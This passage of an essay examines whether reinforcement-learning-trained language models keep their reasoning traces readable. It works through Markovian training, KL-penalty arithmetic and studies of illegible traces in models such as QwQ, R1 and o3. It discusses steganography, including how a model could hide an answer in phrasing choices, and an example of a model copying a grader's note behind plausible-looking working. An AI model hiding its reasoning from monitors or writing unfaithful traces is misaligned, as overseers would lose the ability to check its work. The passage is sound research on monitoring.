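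Removing the answer term raised the GSM8K score to 62.2% but lowered the mean to 62.0%, with the biggest losses on MMLU and the sums. The choice of baseline mattered more. When Viteri and colleagues replaced the comparison within a batch with a running average of past rewards, training collapsed on GSM8K and SVAMP, and the model got no answers right on either. The recipe also worked unevenly on Qwen3 4B, a smaller model from Alibaba. Its GSM8K score rose from 13.0% to 71.6% and its ARC-Challenge score from 39.8% to 85.0%, but its score on the fifteen-number sums rose only from 0.0% to 0.5%.

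The Wikipedia results are weaker. Training raised Llama's score, a normalised log-likelihood of the real continuation, from -3.20 to -2.56. A model trained with the passage in view scored -2.90 despite having more information, so something other than the missing passage must have lowered these scores. In an early version, training raised the share of next tokens predicted correctly from 8.2% to 10.5%, but the original Llama typically gets 16.9% on the same stretch of an article without this set-up. Viteri and colleagues suspect that most of the shortfall comes from the unusual format, a trace followed by the word "Answer:". If so, the trace was partly compensating for a problem that the experiment had created.

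### What happens when the trace is damaged

If the answer depends on the trace, damaging the trace should make the answer worse. Viteri and colleagues deleted or randomly replaced characters, changed digits and cut off part of the text, then compared how much this harmed the Markovian model and a matched model that could still see the question. As the damage became more severe, the Markovian model's extra loss rose from 0.235 to 0.981 nats (units of natural logarithm). An extra loss of 0.981 nats multiplies a probability by about 0.37. The damage reduced the Markovian model's accuracy by 25.0 percentage points more than the other model's on ARC-Challenge, but by 1.5 points less on the sums.

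Part of this difference comes from hiding the question, regardless of what the model has learned. A model that sees only the written reasoning can't go back to the question and start again when that reasoning is garbled, so hiding the question would tend to make even an untrained model more sensitive to such damage.

The difference between tasks fits this explanation. A model can often answer a multiple-choice science question without written reasoning, so when the trace is damaged it can rely on the question instead. It probably can't add fifteen numbers in a single pass, so it needs the written running total even when it can see the numbers. On that task the network's fixed depth already forces the answer to depend on the written reasoning, and hiding the question doesn't increase that dependence.

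An earlier version of the paper compares a model with itself. It measures how much damaging the trace lowers the log-probability of the answer when the question is hidden, then subtracts the drop when the question is visible. This difference grew during training, which Viteri and colleagues take as evidence that the answer had come to depend more on the trace. This is better evidence than the comparison between two models, because the question is hidden in the same way throughout. But the difference would also grow if the traces simply came to contain more useful information, because damaging them would then remove more information that the model can't get from the hidden question.

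At the start of Mistral 7B's training on sums, damaging the trace slightly improved the prediction, so the untrained model's working was making it worse. Fairly early in training, cutting just the last 10% of the trace, where the running total reaches the answer, began to harm the prediction significantly.

### Are the traces ordinary language or a private code?

A private code would also be fragile, so the damage tests can't show that the traces mean the same thing to a person as to the model. Viteri and colleagues argue that the KL penalty and the natural tendencies of gradient descent discourage steganography, hiding a message inside innocent-looking text. They also point to other models' ability to use the traces.

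The argument from the KL penalty treats it as a price for unusual wording. Averaged over the traces the model writes, the divergence is:

KL = E_z[ ln π(z|q) − ln π_ref(z|q) ]

where π_ref(z|q) is the probability that the reference model writes the same trace. In information theory this is a coding cost. Suppose that someone designed the most compact possible code for the reference model's traces. The divergence is the average number of extra nats needed to send the trained model's traces in that code. Ordinary sentences are therefore cheap and strange ones expensive, which gives a model that has to get information into its trace a reason to use ordinary language.

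How strong that reason is depends on the price. Suppose the answer is a three-digit number, and the reader would otherwise have to guess among a thousand possibilities. A writer that already knew the answer could hide it in ten choices between two equally natural phrasings, because ten such choices distinguish 1,024 messages. Each choice costs ln 2, so the whole code costs about 6.9 nats of divergence. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty is about 0.7. The reader's log-probability for the answer rises from about -6.9 to almost zero, so the code brings in ten times what it costs. (This assumes that the reward and the penalty both count whole texts and that the program doesn't rescale either.)

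A penalty at this weight can give plain language a higher net reward than a code, though the code's net reward clearly stays positive. After correct written working, the reference model might give the right total a probability of 0.9, so stating it adds only about 0.1 nats of divergence. The sums are a favourable case because the model needs the written steps to find the total, and the reference model would be likely to write each step. The advantage of plain language would shrink or disappear where the reference model would rarely put the most useful content into words.

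Much the same disagreement arose over an online post, *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*. The post proposed that training would push hidden information into choices that don't affect the text's apparent meaning, such as synonyms and punctuation, where the KL penalty would not apply. A commenter objected that the penalty applies to every change in the distribution. If the reference model gives "My stomach is grumbling" and "I could use a snack" equal probability, always choosing the first is penalized. The post's author accepted this but replied that hiding information is still penalized least where the reference model is uncertain, and that the penalty would be hard to distinguish from the effect of the changes that any improvement at the task brings. The commenter thought that changing the content would be penalized least, because language models predict grammar with much more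 confidence than ideas.

Another reply to the same post describes almost exactly the Markovian set-up, in which a model reads a passage, takes notes, and then answers questions using only the notes. The commenter expected such a model to hide information in the wording of its notes, but saw little reason for hiding when a model can state what it knows and continue. Both points apply here. When the question is hidden, the trace must contain more information, and a tight length limit rewards fitting more into each token. The incentive to do so is strong on Wikipedia, where 50 tokens have to stand in for 200, but weak on the sums, where a plain running total fits within the limit.

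Varying the KL weight could show how much the penalty contributes to readability, but Viteri and colleagues do not do this in their main comparisons or appendices. The penalty would be a good explanation if traces became steadily less readable as the weight fell, but not if they stayed readable at a weight of zero. The penalty's effect also depends on the reward rescaling in step 4. When all the traces in a batch earn similar rewards, rescaling magnifies the small differences between them, which can make a fixed penalty weaker relative to the rewards.

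Training was also limited. It updated only a small set of added weights, and in an early version each run took about five hours on one graphics processor. A code that takes a long time to discover might not appear in runs this short.

### What it means that GPT-2 can read the traces

To test whether only Llama could use its traces, Viteri and colleagues gave them to Mistral, Phi-3.5 and GPT-2, on Wikipedia text and GSM8K. As Llama's training went on, its traces became more useful to these models as well as to Llama. The GPT-2 result is the most interesting because that model dates from 2019 and is much smaller than the others. Viteri and colleagues reason that it shouldn't be able to decode sophisticated steganography, so whatever helps it must be on the surface of the text.

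The result is good evidence that at least part of the useful content in Llama's traces is in a form that separately trained language models share. If the traces had helped only through conventions that Llama invented during training, models without that training would have gained nothing.

It is much weaker evidence that GPT-2 followed any reasoning. Both published mathematics examples from Llama state the final answer in plain words. One ends with "The answer is 761", and the other concludes that a frog weighs 108 more pounds. To benefit from these traces, GPT-2 only has to copy a number. It would do just as well if the sentences before the number were wrong or written in a code.

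The Wikipedia traces are also easy to use without reasoning. One article breaks off after "According to the United States Census Bureau, the town has". The trained model's trace repeats sentences from the start and end of the passage and stops at exactly those words, so the reader can continue directly from there. The untrained model made up a description of the town's scenery and economy and ran out of tokens mid-phrase. The trained trace is legible and more informative, but it consists of text selected from the passage and doesn't describe how the model expects the article to continue.

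The test also cannot rule out a mixture of open and hidden content. GPT-2 could benefit from the open part of a trace while Llama benefits from both. If Llama gained more than GPT-2, it might have learned a code, or it might just be a better reader. Deleting the stated answer before giving GPT-2 the trace would be more revealing, because any benefit would then have to come from the working. Rewording the trace while keeping its meaning would test for information hidden in the phrasing.

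For now, the most direct evidence of legibility is the handful of published traces, which anyone can check. In one, Mistral works through a sum whose correct total is 824. Its running total is correct until it writes "609 + 95 = 694", which should be 704, and the mistake carries through to a final total of 814. A reader can find the error in a few seconds, which is what developers hope readable reasoning will allow, but a few examples of simple arithmetic can't show how often readers could find errors in harder tasks.

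### A sufficient trace need not be a faithful one

Markovian training rewards traces that are sufficient, meaning that a reader who has nothing else can get the answer from them. Sufficiency is easy to mistake for faithfulness. In the first stage of the method, the model reads the question and writes the trace. In the second, it reads the trace and gives the answer without seeing the question, so the trace is its only source of information about the problem. But the model may already have decided on the answer when it wrote the trace.

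In the earlier example of 17 × 23, one trace showed the schoolbook working although the model had copied 391 from a grader's note. Under Markovian training, that trace would earn full reward, and the answer would depend on it completely. The overseer would still never learn about the note, because the model used it while writing the trace, before the program removed the prompt.

The same is true of the medical traces that Bürger and colleagues studied, in which a patient's sex influenced the diagnosis without being mentioned. Hiding the patient's details from the answering stage would stop them from affecting the answer directly, but they could still affect which diagnosis the trace supported. Phan and colleagues' helper model, which wrote ordinary-looking reasoning and then pasted in the answer, would also pass a sufficiency test.

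Markovian training provides a complete record of the second stage's input. A fact about the question can affect the answer only by affecting the text of the trace, so an overseer who could decode all of that text would have all the information the answering model received. This helps catch a model that writes one thing and answers on the basis of another, but not a model whose trace presents a good argument for a conclusion it reached some other way.

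An appendix by Viteri and colleagues discusses a related problem with a thought experiment from earlier alignment research. An AI guards a diamond and can predict what a security camera will show. Training it to write messages that help a person predict the camera images would make the messages informative about the images. But if a thief had tampered with the camera, the most useful message for predicting the images might describe a diamond that was no longer there. Viteri and colleagues accept that their approach favours what a person labelling the images would believe over what is in the room.

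Viteri and colleagues have not tested the traces on people, but they suggest asking people to read a trace and predict the answer, and possibly using the readers' success as part of the reward. This would measure whether a person can use the text, rather than whether a model can, which is much closer to measuring legibility. The readers would need to see traces without the final answer, since they could otherwise copy it. Even if they predicted every answer correctly, this would show that the working was legible and sufficient to reach the answer, but not that the model had reached it that way.

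## Why might the reward pull the text away from ordinary language?

An outcome reward gives readable and unreadable traces the same score if they help equally with the answer, so readability has to come from something else. The starting model already writes ordinary prose, a KL penalty discourages departures from it, and training samples only a tiny share of possible texts. Developers can also ask for readable text directly, for example with a trace reward.

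When the reward doesn't directly score readability, the text moves away from ordinary language only if odd text leads to higher reward or something in the training process favours it by accident. Researchers have proposed explanations of both kinds.

### How much extra reward an odd trace needs

With a KL penalty of weight β, training tries to maximise:

J = E_z[ R(z) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

R(z) is the reward for trace z, and the formulas leave out q because the question stays the same throughout. Writing the divergence as the average of ln π(z) − ln π_ref(z) lets the reward move inside the logarithm:

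J = −β · E_z[ ln( π(z) / (π_ref(z) · exp(R(z)/β)) ) ]

The expression under π(z) is not a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its sum over all traces, Z, produces one:

π*(z) = π_ref(z) · exp(R(z)/β) / Z

J = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on the trained model. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. J is therefore highest when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out this proof. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret π* as an updated belief, with the reference model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence.

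For any two traces, the formula gives the odds between them after ideal training:

ln[ π*(odd) / π*(readable) ] = ln[ π_ref(odd) / π_ref(readable) ] + [ R(odd) − R(readable) ] / β

If the two rewards are equal, the last term is zero for any positive β, and the odd trace stays exactly as rare relative to the readable one as it was before training. The value of β matters a great deal when the rewards differ.

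Suppose an odd trace is 60 nats less likely than a readable one under the reference model. Over 600 tokens, that is 0.1 nats per token, so each token is about 10% less likely on average. Suppose also that the odd trace gets 0.5 nats more reward, meaning it makes the correct answer about 1.65 times as probable.

| β | Effect of the reference model | Effect of the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
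| 0.1 | −60 | +5 | Readable trace ahead by 55 nats |
| 0.0083 | −60 | +60 | Roughly a tie |
| 0.005 | −60 | +100 | Odd trace ahead by 40 nats |

At β = 0.1, the readable trace is about 10^24 times as likely as the odd one. At β = 0.005, a modest gain in reward outweighs the model's entire tendency to write normally. Real training involves many traces of both kinds, so the relevant comparison is between the total probability of all the useful odd traces and that of all the useful readable ones.

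The penalty protects readability only indirectly. A model could use 60 nats on an unusual but clear style, or far fewer on giving one important word a private meaning.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out that with no KL penalty, the ideal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring texts, even if their advantage in reward is tiny. They add that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They cite work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which models trained for reward wrote less fluent or less varied text.

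### What training can reach

The formula describes the result of ideal training, but a policy gradient reinforces only what the model samples. If the reference model is reasonably likely to produce ordinary traces, it will produce a trace 60 nats less likely only about once in 10^26 attempts, which is practically never.

The model can only get there gradually. If the 60 nats are spread over 60 odd word choices at one nat each, many traces will contain a few of them. When these choices raise the reward, training makes them more common, and traces with a few more become likely enough to be sampled. Training can therefore find a shorthand in which every abbreviation helps a little, but not a code that works only once all 60 choices are in place, because none of the earlier steps would raise the reward.

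Learning from its own samples may also keep a model close to where it began. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on new tasks with a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty. On science questions, two methods that used the model's own samples kept it closer to the original than two methods that used supplied text, at the same accuracy. One of the sampling methods used only correct outputs and the other also used incorrect ones, which made little difference.

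Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, for a simplified setting with a 0/1 reward, that a policy gradient converges to the policy closest in KL divergence to the starting one among those that always succeed. If the network can represent it, that policy is the starting model with its failures filtered out. Two traces that always lead to the right answer would keep their original odds relative to each other. A trace that always succeeds would gain only a factor of two over one that succeeds half the time, which is about 0.7 nats, far less than 60.

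On this account, a 0/1 reward should hardly affect readability. But the proof assumes a mathematically convenient family of policies, and the experiments used small models and measured forgotten skills, not text quality. The result is still a good reason to expect slow drift under a plain 0/1 reward, though it is less reassuring for graded rewards, which keep favouring the better of two successful traces, and for rewards that penalise length.

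### Agents that drifted in earlier experiments

Reward had already pulled agents away from human language before reasoning models existed. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) had two agents exchange symbols so that one could work out the attributes of an object only the other could see. The agents began with no language. Most of the languages they invented earned nearly perfect rewards, but people could not interpret them.

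Agents can drift from human language even when they start from it. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, first trained agents to imitate people negotiating over how to divide a few objects, then used reinforcement learning to improve the deals. When both agents kept learning, their messages diverged from human language, so the researchers held one agent fixed. A fixed partner discourages private codes, as the frozen reader does in early Markovian training.

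*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) studied two translation agents, one turning French into English and the other turning that English into German. When only the German earned a reward, the English drifted away from ordinary English. The best remedy combined a language model's score, which protected the grammar, with a link to pictures, which protected the meaning. A KL penalty resembles the language model's score, so it may also protect grammar better than meaning.

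The English in that chain has much the same role as a reasoning trace, since it is only there to help produce a later output. A model that reads its own trace can adapt to it even more easily than a second agent could, because the same weights learn to write and to read. However, the agents of 2017 to 2019 were tiny by current standards and had learned from far less human text, so training could change their language more easily.

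### Words that are rewarded for being nearby

Odd text can also become more common without helping the model. Caleb Biddulph (2025), in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, argues that many patterns in reasoning traces are leftovers of training, like vestigial organs. Policy gradients reward whole traces, so they also reinforce words that tend to accompany success without contributing to it.

Suppose a model samples eight traces for a question and four are correct. Under GRPO, each correct trace has an advantage of +1 and each incorrect trace has an advantage of −1. If a phrase that contributes nothing to the reasoning appears in three correct traces and one incorrect trace, its advantages sum to +2, which pushes the model to use it more. These coincidences should mostly cancel over many questions, but a phrase that regularly follows a good reasoning step will stay associated with success. Once the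 model answers correctly every time, all the advantages are zero and training no longer removes the phrase.

Biddulph's main evidence comes from a model that approved or rejected loan applications. The reward followed a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. The trained model's decisions matched the rule 99.5% of the time when it wrote its reasoning first. At Biddulph's request, Andy Arditi, who had worked on the original experiment, forced the model to decide immediately. It then matched the rule 73.6% of the time with the original instructions, which asked for reasoning, and 81.3% of the time with instructions that didn't.

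Biddulph concludes that the model mostly didn't need its reasoning, and attributes the drop in accuracy to the unfamiliar format. That conclusion may be too strong. If guessing would be right half the time, the model kept only about half to two thirds of its advantage over guessing, and some of the loss could equally have occurred because the model was using the text.

The same idea explains why, in the loan experiments, training made the model mention some relevant attributes more often and others less often. Mentions of an attribute tended to increase if using it was initially correlated with correct decisions, and to decrease if using it was correlated with wrong ones. For example, if the hidden rule was to approve applicants with negative net income, a model that discussed income would usually sensibly reject them and lose the reward. Training therefore favoured traces that omitted or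 downplayed income, even as the model learned to follow the rule.

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) extends this explanation from idle reasoning to unreadable reasoning. If a model happens to repeat a word after a good step and then answers correctly, the reward reinforces both the step and the repetition. According to Meta's report on its CWM coding model, quoted in a reply to the post, gibberish declined early in training but sometimes increased later, when successful traces happened to contain it.

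### Other causes and what they predict

1a3orn lists six possible causes, which could operate together, and suggests evidence that would tell them apart.

| Proposed cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model has found a more efficient language | Removing the odd words greatly reduces accuracy, and their frequencies follow the statistical pattern common to human languages |
| Idle words have accompanied success | Removing them costs little or nothing |
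| Filler helps the model abandon a stuck line of thought | Odd text comes in long blocks, removing it costs some accuracy, and models with access to tools write less of it |
| The model is hiding its reasoning from people | Odd text is more common when the model has reason to expect monitoring |
| The wording changes at random | Penalising odd text costs no accuracy |
| Learned routines interfere with each other | Odd text appears on unusual combinations of topics and doesn't increase greatly over training |

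1a3orn thinks models are unlikely to change their language to hide their reasoning, as long as developers don't train on the content of the trace. On science puzzles, where it had little to hide, OpenAI's o3 used the word "marinade" 8,344 times as often as ordinary human text does, compared with 6,943 times as often on puzzles designed to test its alignment. 1a3orn also thinks random change can't fully explain the unusual language, because penalising non-human language seems to reduce performance somewhat.

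Tests that remove text are harder to interpret than the table suggests. Removing a model's usual words puts it in an unfamiliar situation, so its accuracy may fall even if those words weren't helping it reach the answer. Biddulph's loan test has the same weakness.

Pressure to be short is the most common explanation for clipped text. Long traces use more compute, so developers often deduct some reward for every token. The reward then favours traces with fewer small words, as long as the answer is unaffected. Dropping a word is a net gain whenever the deduction it avoids exceeds β times the nats it adds to the KL divergence. Biddulph accepted in the comments on his post that a length penalty would probably eliminate idle reasoning, but warned that it would also reward fitting more reasoning into fewer tokens. He also noted that some models drop words such as "the" and "is", which the theory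 of idle words doesn't easily explain.

Pressure to be short may not explain the odd forms, because some of them take more tokens than ordinary words. *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, an online post, checked this for DeepSeek V3.2, a model trained with a length penalty. On puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model's traces became terser as they went on, and it began abbreviating the names. "Dog" and "Fish" take one token each, but "Dg" and "Fs" take two each. One passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and 89 with the words written out.

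This is good evidence that the model did not develop an efficient new language, but it covers only a narrow kind of puzzle, and the comparison restored abbreviated words, not missing ones. The dropped verbs probably did save tokens. A length penalty could have led the model to write in the general style of hurried notes, including parts that saved no tokens.

Training can also go wrong. In the discussion under the post, one participant describes o3's repetitive text as a weakness or the result of bugs. On that view, a better training setup would make the reasoning both more readable and more effective, and companies would have a commercial reason to fix the problem. If the model has instead developed a more efficient language, making its reasoning readable would reduce performance.

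*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain of Thought* found nonsense tokens that seemed to serve no function, but raised the possibility that a model could learn to use them over longer training. The answer term in the gradient could train the model to use such a token as a signal, as with the odd abbreviation described earlier. Two experiments could then lead to different conclusions about whether odd text matters because one stopped training earlier.

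### Text that helps without being valid reasoning

All these explanations assume that text can be useful, or at least harmless, even if it contains nothing true about the problem. The dots that Pfau and colleagues used in 2024 are the extreme case, but their model needed dense supervision to benefit from them, and an outcome reward doesn't provide that.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, from September 2026, tested text with more content, using iGSM, a generator of artificial grade-school math problems. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of organs of each type in a manatee, and the task is to find the number of organs in a marsh. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23. Because the generator records which quantities depend on which, a program can check every step of a trace for undefined names, wrong inputs and arithmetic errors.

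The researchers trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch on problems needing up to 15 operations. Some models learned from valid traces, some from traces that belonged to a different problem, and some from traces whose opening sentences had their tokens shuffled, giving text such as "Def Salt w so's". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Traces used in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
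|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| All shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Taken from another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

A trace can be useful without being a valid derivation. None of the models trained on damaged traces wrote a valid one, but the model trained on traces with 30% of their sentences shuffled scored 74.9% at 15 operations, compared with 24.7% for a model that wrote no trace.

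The nonsense itself may not have helped the model, since the later sentences were intact and the shuffled block still contained the right names and numbers. When every sentence was shuffled, the model did worse than with no trace. It also did slightly worse with traces from other problems than with none, so the 81.7% shows only that a model can write irrelevant text and still answer easy questions.

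Training a model only on correct traces did not guarantee valid output either. The share of its right answers that came with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. Just over half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had no error in form or arithmetic and failed only when the program compared them with the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity. Some of the right answers were probably lucky, since always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time.

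The models also wrote unnecessary steps out of habit. When the researchers kept a problem's text but asked for a different quantity, the models sometimes computed things the new question didn't need, and between 89% and 97% of these extra steps would have helped answer the original question. This resembles Biddulph's leftovers, but the experiment used only supervised training. It shows that useful text and valid text can differ, but not that a reward would make them differ.

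### The case for staying readable

The opposing argument is that the model has already learned from the enormous number of worked problems in human writing, so readable steps are both likely to be sampled and likely to help from the start of training. Hanna and Corrado's grid experiment showed the same advantage on a small scale, since symbols that already triggered a skill were the quickest to learn to use.

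Ordinary words also leave little need for a private code. Someone replying to 1a3orn's post argued that the choice between "robust plan", "clear plan" and "smart plan" could carry hidden information. 1a3orn answered that these words already differ in meaning, so a model with something to express could use the one that fits. 1a3orn also cites research suggesting that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens patterns a model already has, and that even deliberately teaching language models to reason in hidden codes is difficult.

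*The Unintelligibility is Ours* compares models with people, who invent notation to solve problems, as with calculus, but hardly ever invent a whole language. It also argues that English can carry far more information per word than most traces do, so models could make their traces much denser before needing anything other than English.

Even strange errors in a model's reasoning can come from human writing. DeepSeek V3.2 sometimes switched to Chinese and wrote a character that made no sense but sounded the same as the right one. People make this mistake when they type Chinese by its pronunciation. The model doesn't type, so it presumably copied the mistake from human notes. The post takes this as a sign that clipped and mixed text comes from hurried human writing rather than a new language.

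Several commenters found the comparison with people unconvincing. People almost always use language to communicate, which keeps it understandable, while a reasoning trace trained under an outcome reward has no reader except the model itself. Human languages also drift gradually, without anyone setting out to invent one. And text derived from English can still be unreadable to others, as private notes often are.

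The two sides partly agree. Most of the critics in that discussion expect familiar words to take on unfamiliar meanings rather than a new language to emerge, and 1a3orn accepts that a model might develop a little jargon. They disagree about how far a model's language would drift if nobody intervened. The legible traces of many recent models seem to support 1a3orn's view, but companies often don't disclose whether they trained on readable traces or rewarded legible text, so the traces also fit the view that those models would have drifted without such training.

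## Which trained models write unreadable reasoning, and do they make use of it?

Reports of unreadable reasoning cover different kinds of text. An OpenAI model trained on coding tasks mostly dropped small words: "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely? Many details. Hard." Anyone who knows the task can fill the gaps. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, wrote "we can glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which is made of English words but has no obvious meaning. In a chemistry trace, DeepSeek-R1 wrote "benz Sibelius" where it needed the molecule benzyne, and later "Mom likes y'all base abstracts". Other R1 traces have Chinese characters in the middle of chemical formulas.

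*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) quotes illegible text from all three models and measures how common it is across fourteen models, including R1. Researchers still cited the study in October 2026, but its most striking result, for R1, seems to have come from a badly configured server.

### Jose's survey

Jose tested fourteen models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and removed the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3 235B, and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. The other four, included for comparison, were Kimi K2, two models trained to imitate R1's output, and DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek trained R1 and R1-Zero.

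OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the traces, giving higher scores to text that was harder to read. Jose also cut traces into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had GPT-4o grade each one, to see where in a trace the text became hard to read. Chunks that scored 1 were ordinary prose, those at 3 had some condensed phrasing, and those above 5 were hard to monitor. The "Sibelius" passage scored 5 and the one about Mom scored 8.

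Every reasoning model except Claude wrote some illegible traces. The average illegibility score was 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1 and 3.78 for QwQ. Qwen3's traces were less illegible, but Alibaba had trained it on clean traces in two stages, one of them after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 almost never produced illegible text, and Jose took the contrast with R1 as evidence that reinforcement learning was the cause. Model size made little difference.

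The traces usually began in clear prose and became less legible as they went on, but the final answer was legible again. This counts against the idea that these models simply lose coherence in long texts. Jose suggests that the habit of writing prose weakens over the course of a trace, as the model's own output becomes less like anything it saw in training. Traces for harder questions were also less legible, even after he adjusted the scores for length.

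### R1 on a different server

DeepSeek published R1's weights, so any company can run the model. Jose used it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies that host open models. The blogger nostalgebraist had also used R1 this way and found its traces long but fluent. But badly configured hosts sometimes made it produce nearly random words, much like those in Jose's examples.

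In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist (2026) reran Jose's code with the same 100 questions, three traces per question and the same grader, changing only the host.

| R1's results | Jose's host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from the new host scored above 5, and nostalgebraist found none that was illegible in any meaningful sense. The three that scored 5 were chemistry traces that the grader called repetitive or convoluted. The accuracy gap between the hosts was largest on the questions where Jose's traces had been least legible. On questions where his traces averaged 7 or more, R1 was wrong 78% of the time on the original host and 48% on the new one.

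The accuracy figures matter because there is no reference version to compare with. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, and both hosts appear to have run the model at the same reduced numerical precision. But a hosting fault would probably damage the answers as well as the prose, and the host with the garbled traces also gave worse answers. Jose found this convincing and replied that bad hosting had contaminated his results, so the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims.

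Bad hosting still doesn't quite explain why Jose's models always returned to legible text when they answered, since nostalgebraist says that badly configured hosts garble R1's answers as well as its traces. Hosting problems also affect other models. In comments on *not pinning your openrouter provider might invalidate your …*, users report stray words such as "pigeons" in Claude Opus 4.6's answers through OpenRouter, but not through Anthropic's own service.

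*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes another attempt to reproduce the survey. It also found no word salad in R1, but it used the same replacement host, so it adds little independent confirmation. QwQ's new traces, however, were at least as illegible as the original ones.

The same post raises doubts about the grading. GPT-4o gave Jose's old R1 traces much the same scores as before, so the grader had not changed, but other grader models disagreed with it considerably about QwQ's traces. GPT-4o also gave worse scores to traces that switched language coherently and to traces in which the model was confused in plain English, though an overseer could follow both. Jose had heard a similar complaint, that the grader marked down legible reasoning for being hard to follow, but he thought this was a smaller problem than the hosting.

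After these corrections, R1 no longer belongs on the list, at least for word salad. The comparison with DeepSeek-V3 is then much weaker evidence, because both models write legibly when they run properly. R1-Zero stays on the list because DeepSeek itself reported poor readability and mixed languages, but its score in the survey is now doubtful. QwQ is the best-supported example among the open models. Jose thinks hosting affected its results less, but he isn't confident of that. The evidence on o3 comes from traces that OpenAI and outside evaluators published, so OpenRouter didn't affect it.

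### Does QwQ need its illegible text?

Jose ran two tests to see whether the odd text helps QwQ answer. In the first, he cut each trace at the first chunk that scored 6 or more, gave QwQ only the part before the cut, and made it answer immediately. QwQ did much worse than before, but it should have done about as well if all the useful reasoning were in the legible part.

Jose's summary of the paper reports a 36% increase in incorrect answers, while the paper's abstract reports a 53% fall in accuracy. The two figures could describe the same change if partly correct answers count as incorrect. If QwQ went from about 40% correct to about 19%, its accuracy fell by 53%, and its share of incorrect answers rose from 60% to 81%, an increase of about 35%. A starting point near 40% is plausible, since R1 got about that share right on questions from the same set.

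The test is flawed because a cut removes everything after it, legible or not. If a trace sets up a chemistry problem, produces three lines of gibberish and then works out the answer in plain English, the cut removes the working along with the gibberish, and QwQ's accuracy would fall even if the gibberish had contributed nothing. A commenter on Jose's post made this objection. Jose had already repeated the test with chunks of 500 characters and got similar results, which makes it less likely that he was discarding legible text from the same chunk as the gibberish, but the cuts still removed any legible text in later chunks.

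Forcing an immediate answer also puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, which was a weakness of Biddulph's loan test too. QwQ had been trained to finish its reasoning, but here it had to stop partway, often in the middle of a sentence. When Jose let it continue from the cut instead, it very often wrote at least as much new reasoning as he had removed, so he could not tell how much the removed text had helped.

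The commenter proposed a cleaner experiment, which would delete only the nonsensical words, keep the legible text around them, and train the model on the edited traces until it was used to them. If its accuracy recovered, the model had not been using the deleted words. He gave a 90% chance that the loss in accuracy would be no more than 3% for any model in the study. Jose expected a bigger loss for traces as illegible as o3's, partly because he doubted that an editor could tell which words to keep. Biddulph suggested replacing the deleted words with dots, in case the model was using them only for extra computation. Jose had considered a similar experiment but never ran it.

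For his second test, Jose sampled 100 traces from QwQ for each question and checked whether the less legible ones reached the right answer more or less often. Comparing traces for the same question controls for difficulty, which matters because harder questions lead to both more illegible reasoning and more wrong answers. Less legible traces were more often correct for some questions and less often correct for others. The average correlation was 0.061, so legibility accounted for about 0.4% of the variation in correctness.

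Taken at face value, the two results suggest that QwQ uses its strange text but gains no advantage from the strangeness. QwQ does worse when it has to stop writing where its prose becomes unreadable, so some of what it writes after that point is useful. But the strangest traces did not succeed more often, as they should have if the strange text were a more powerful language for thinking. Jose concluded that QwQ probably had not invented an efficient code. He preferred the explanation that the odd words are leftovers of training that still help to prompt the next useful step.

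Sullivan and Koller (2026) go further in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, taking the result of the first test to suggest that text which is nonsense to people is still "useful for" the model and therefore legible to it. The test can't support that conclusion, because a row of meaningless dots can also raise a model's accuracy, and the text after the cut might have helped only because it was legible to people.

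Length confounds the correlation test, because more illegible traces tend to be longer, and longer traces can be better or worse for reasons unrelated to wording. A commenter later gave QwQ its own complete traces and sampled several answers from each one. More illegible traces led to more correct answers than usual for the question, but the effect disappeared after controlling for length. This is also consistent with QwQ gaining nothing from the illegibility itself.

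Jose and nostalgebraist came to agree that R1's traces from the faulty host were no better than the legible ones it could have written, but that they may still have been better than stopping early. That possible benefit also matters for monitoring, because if a model gets some benefit from text its overseers can't read, they miss part of its reasoning, even if legible text would have helped it more.

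### Nonsense that a model learns to work around

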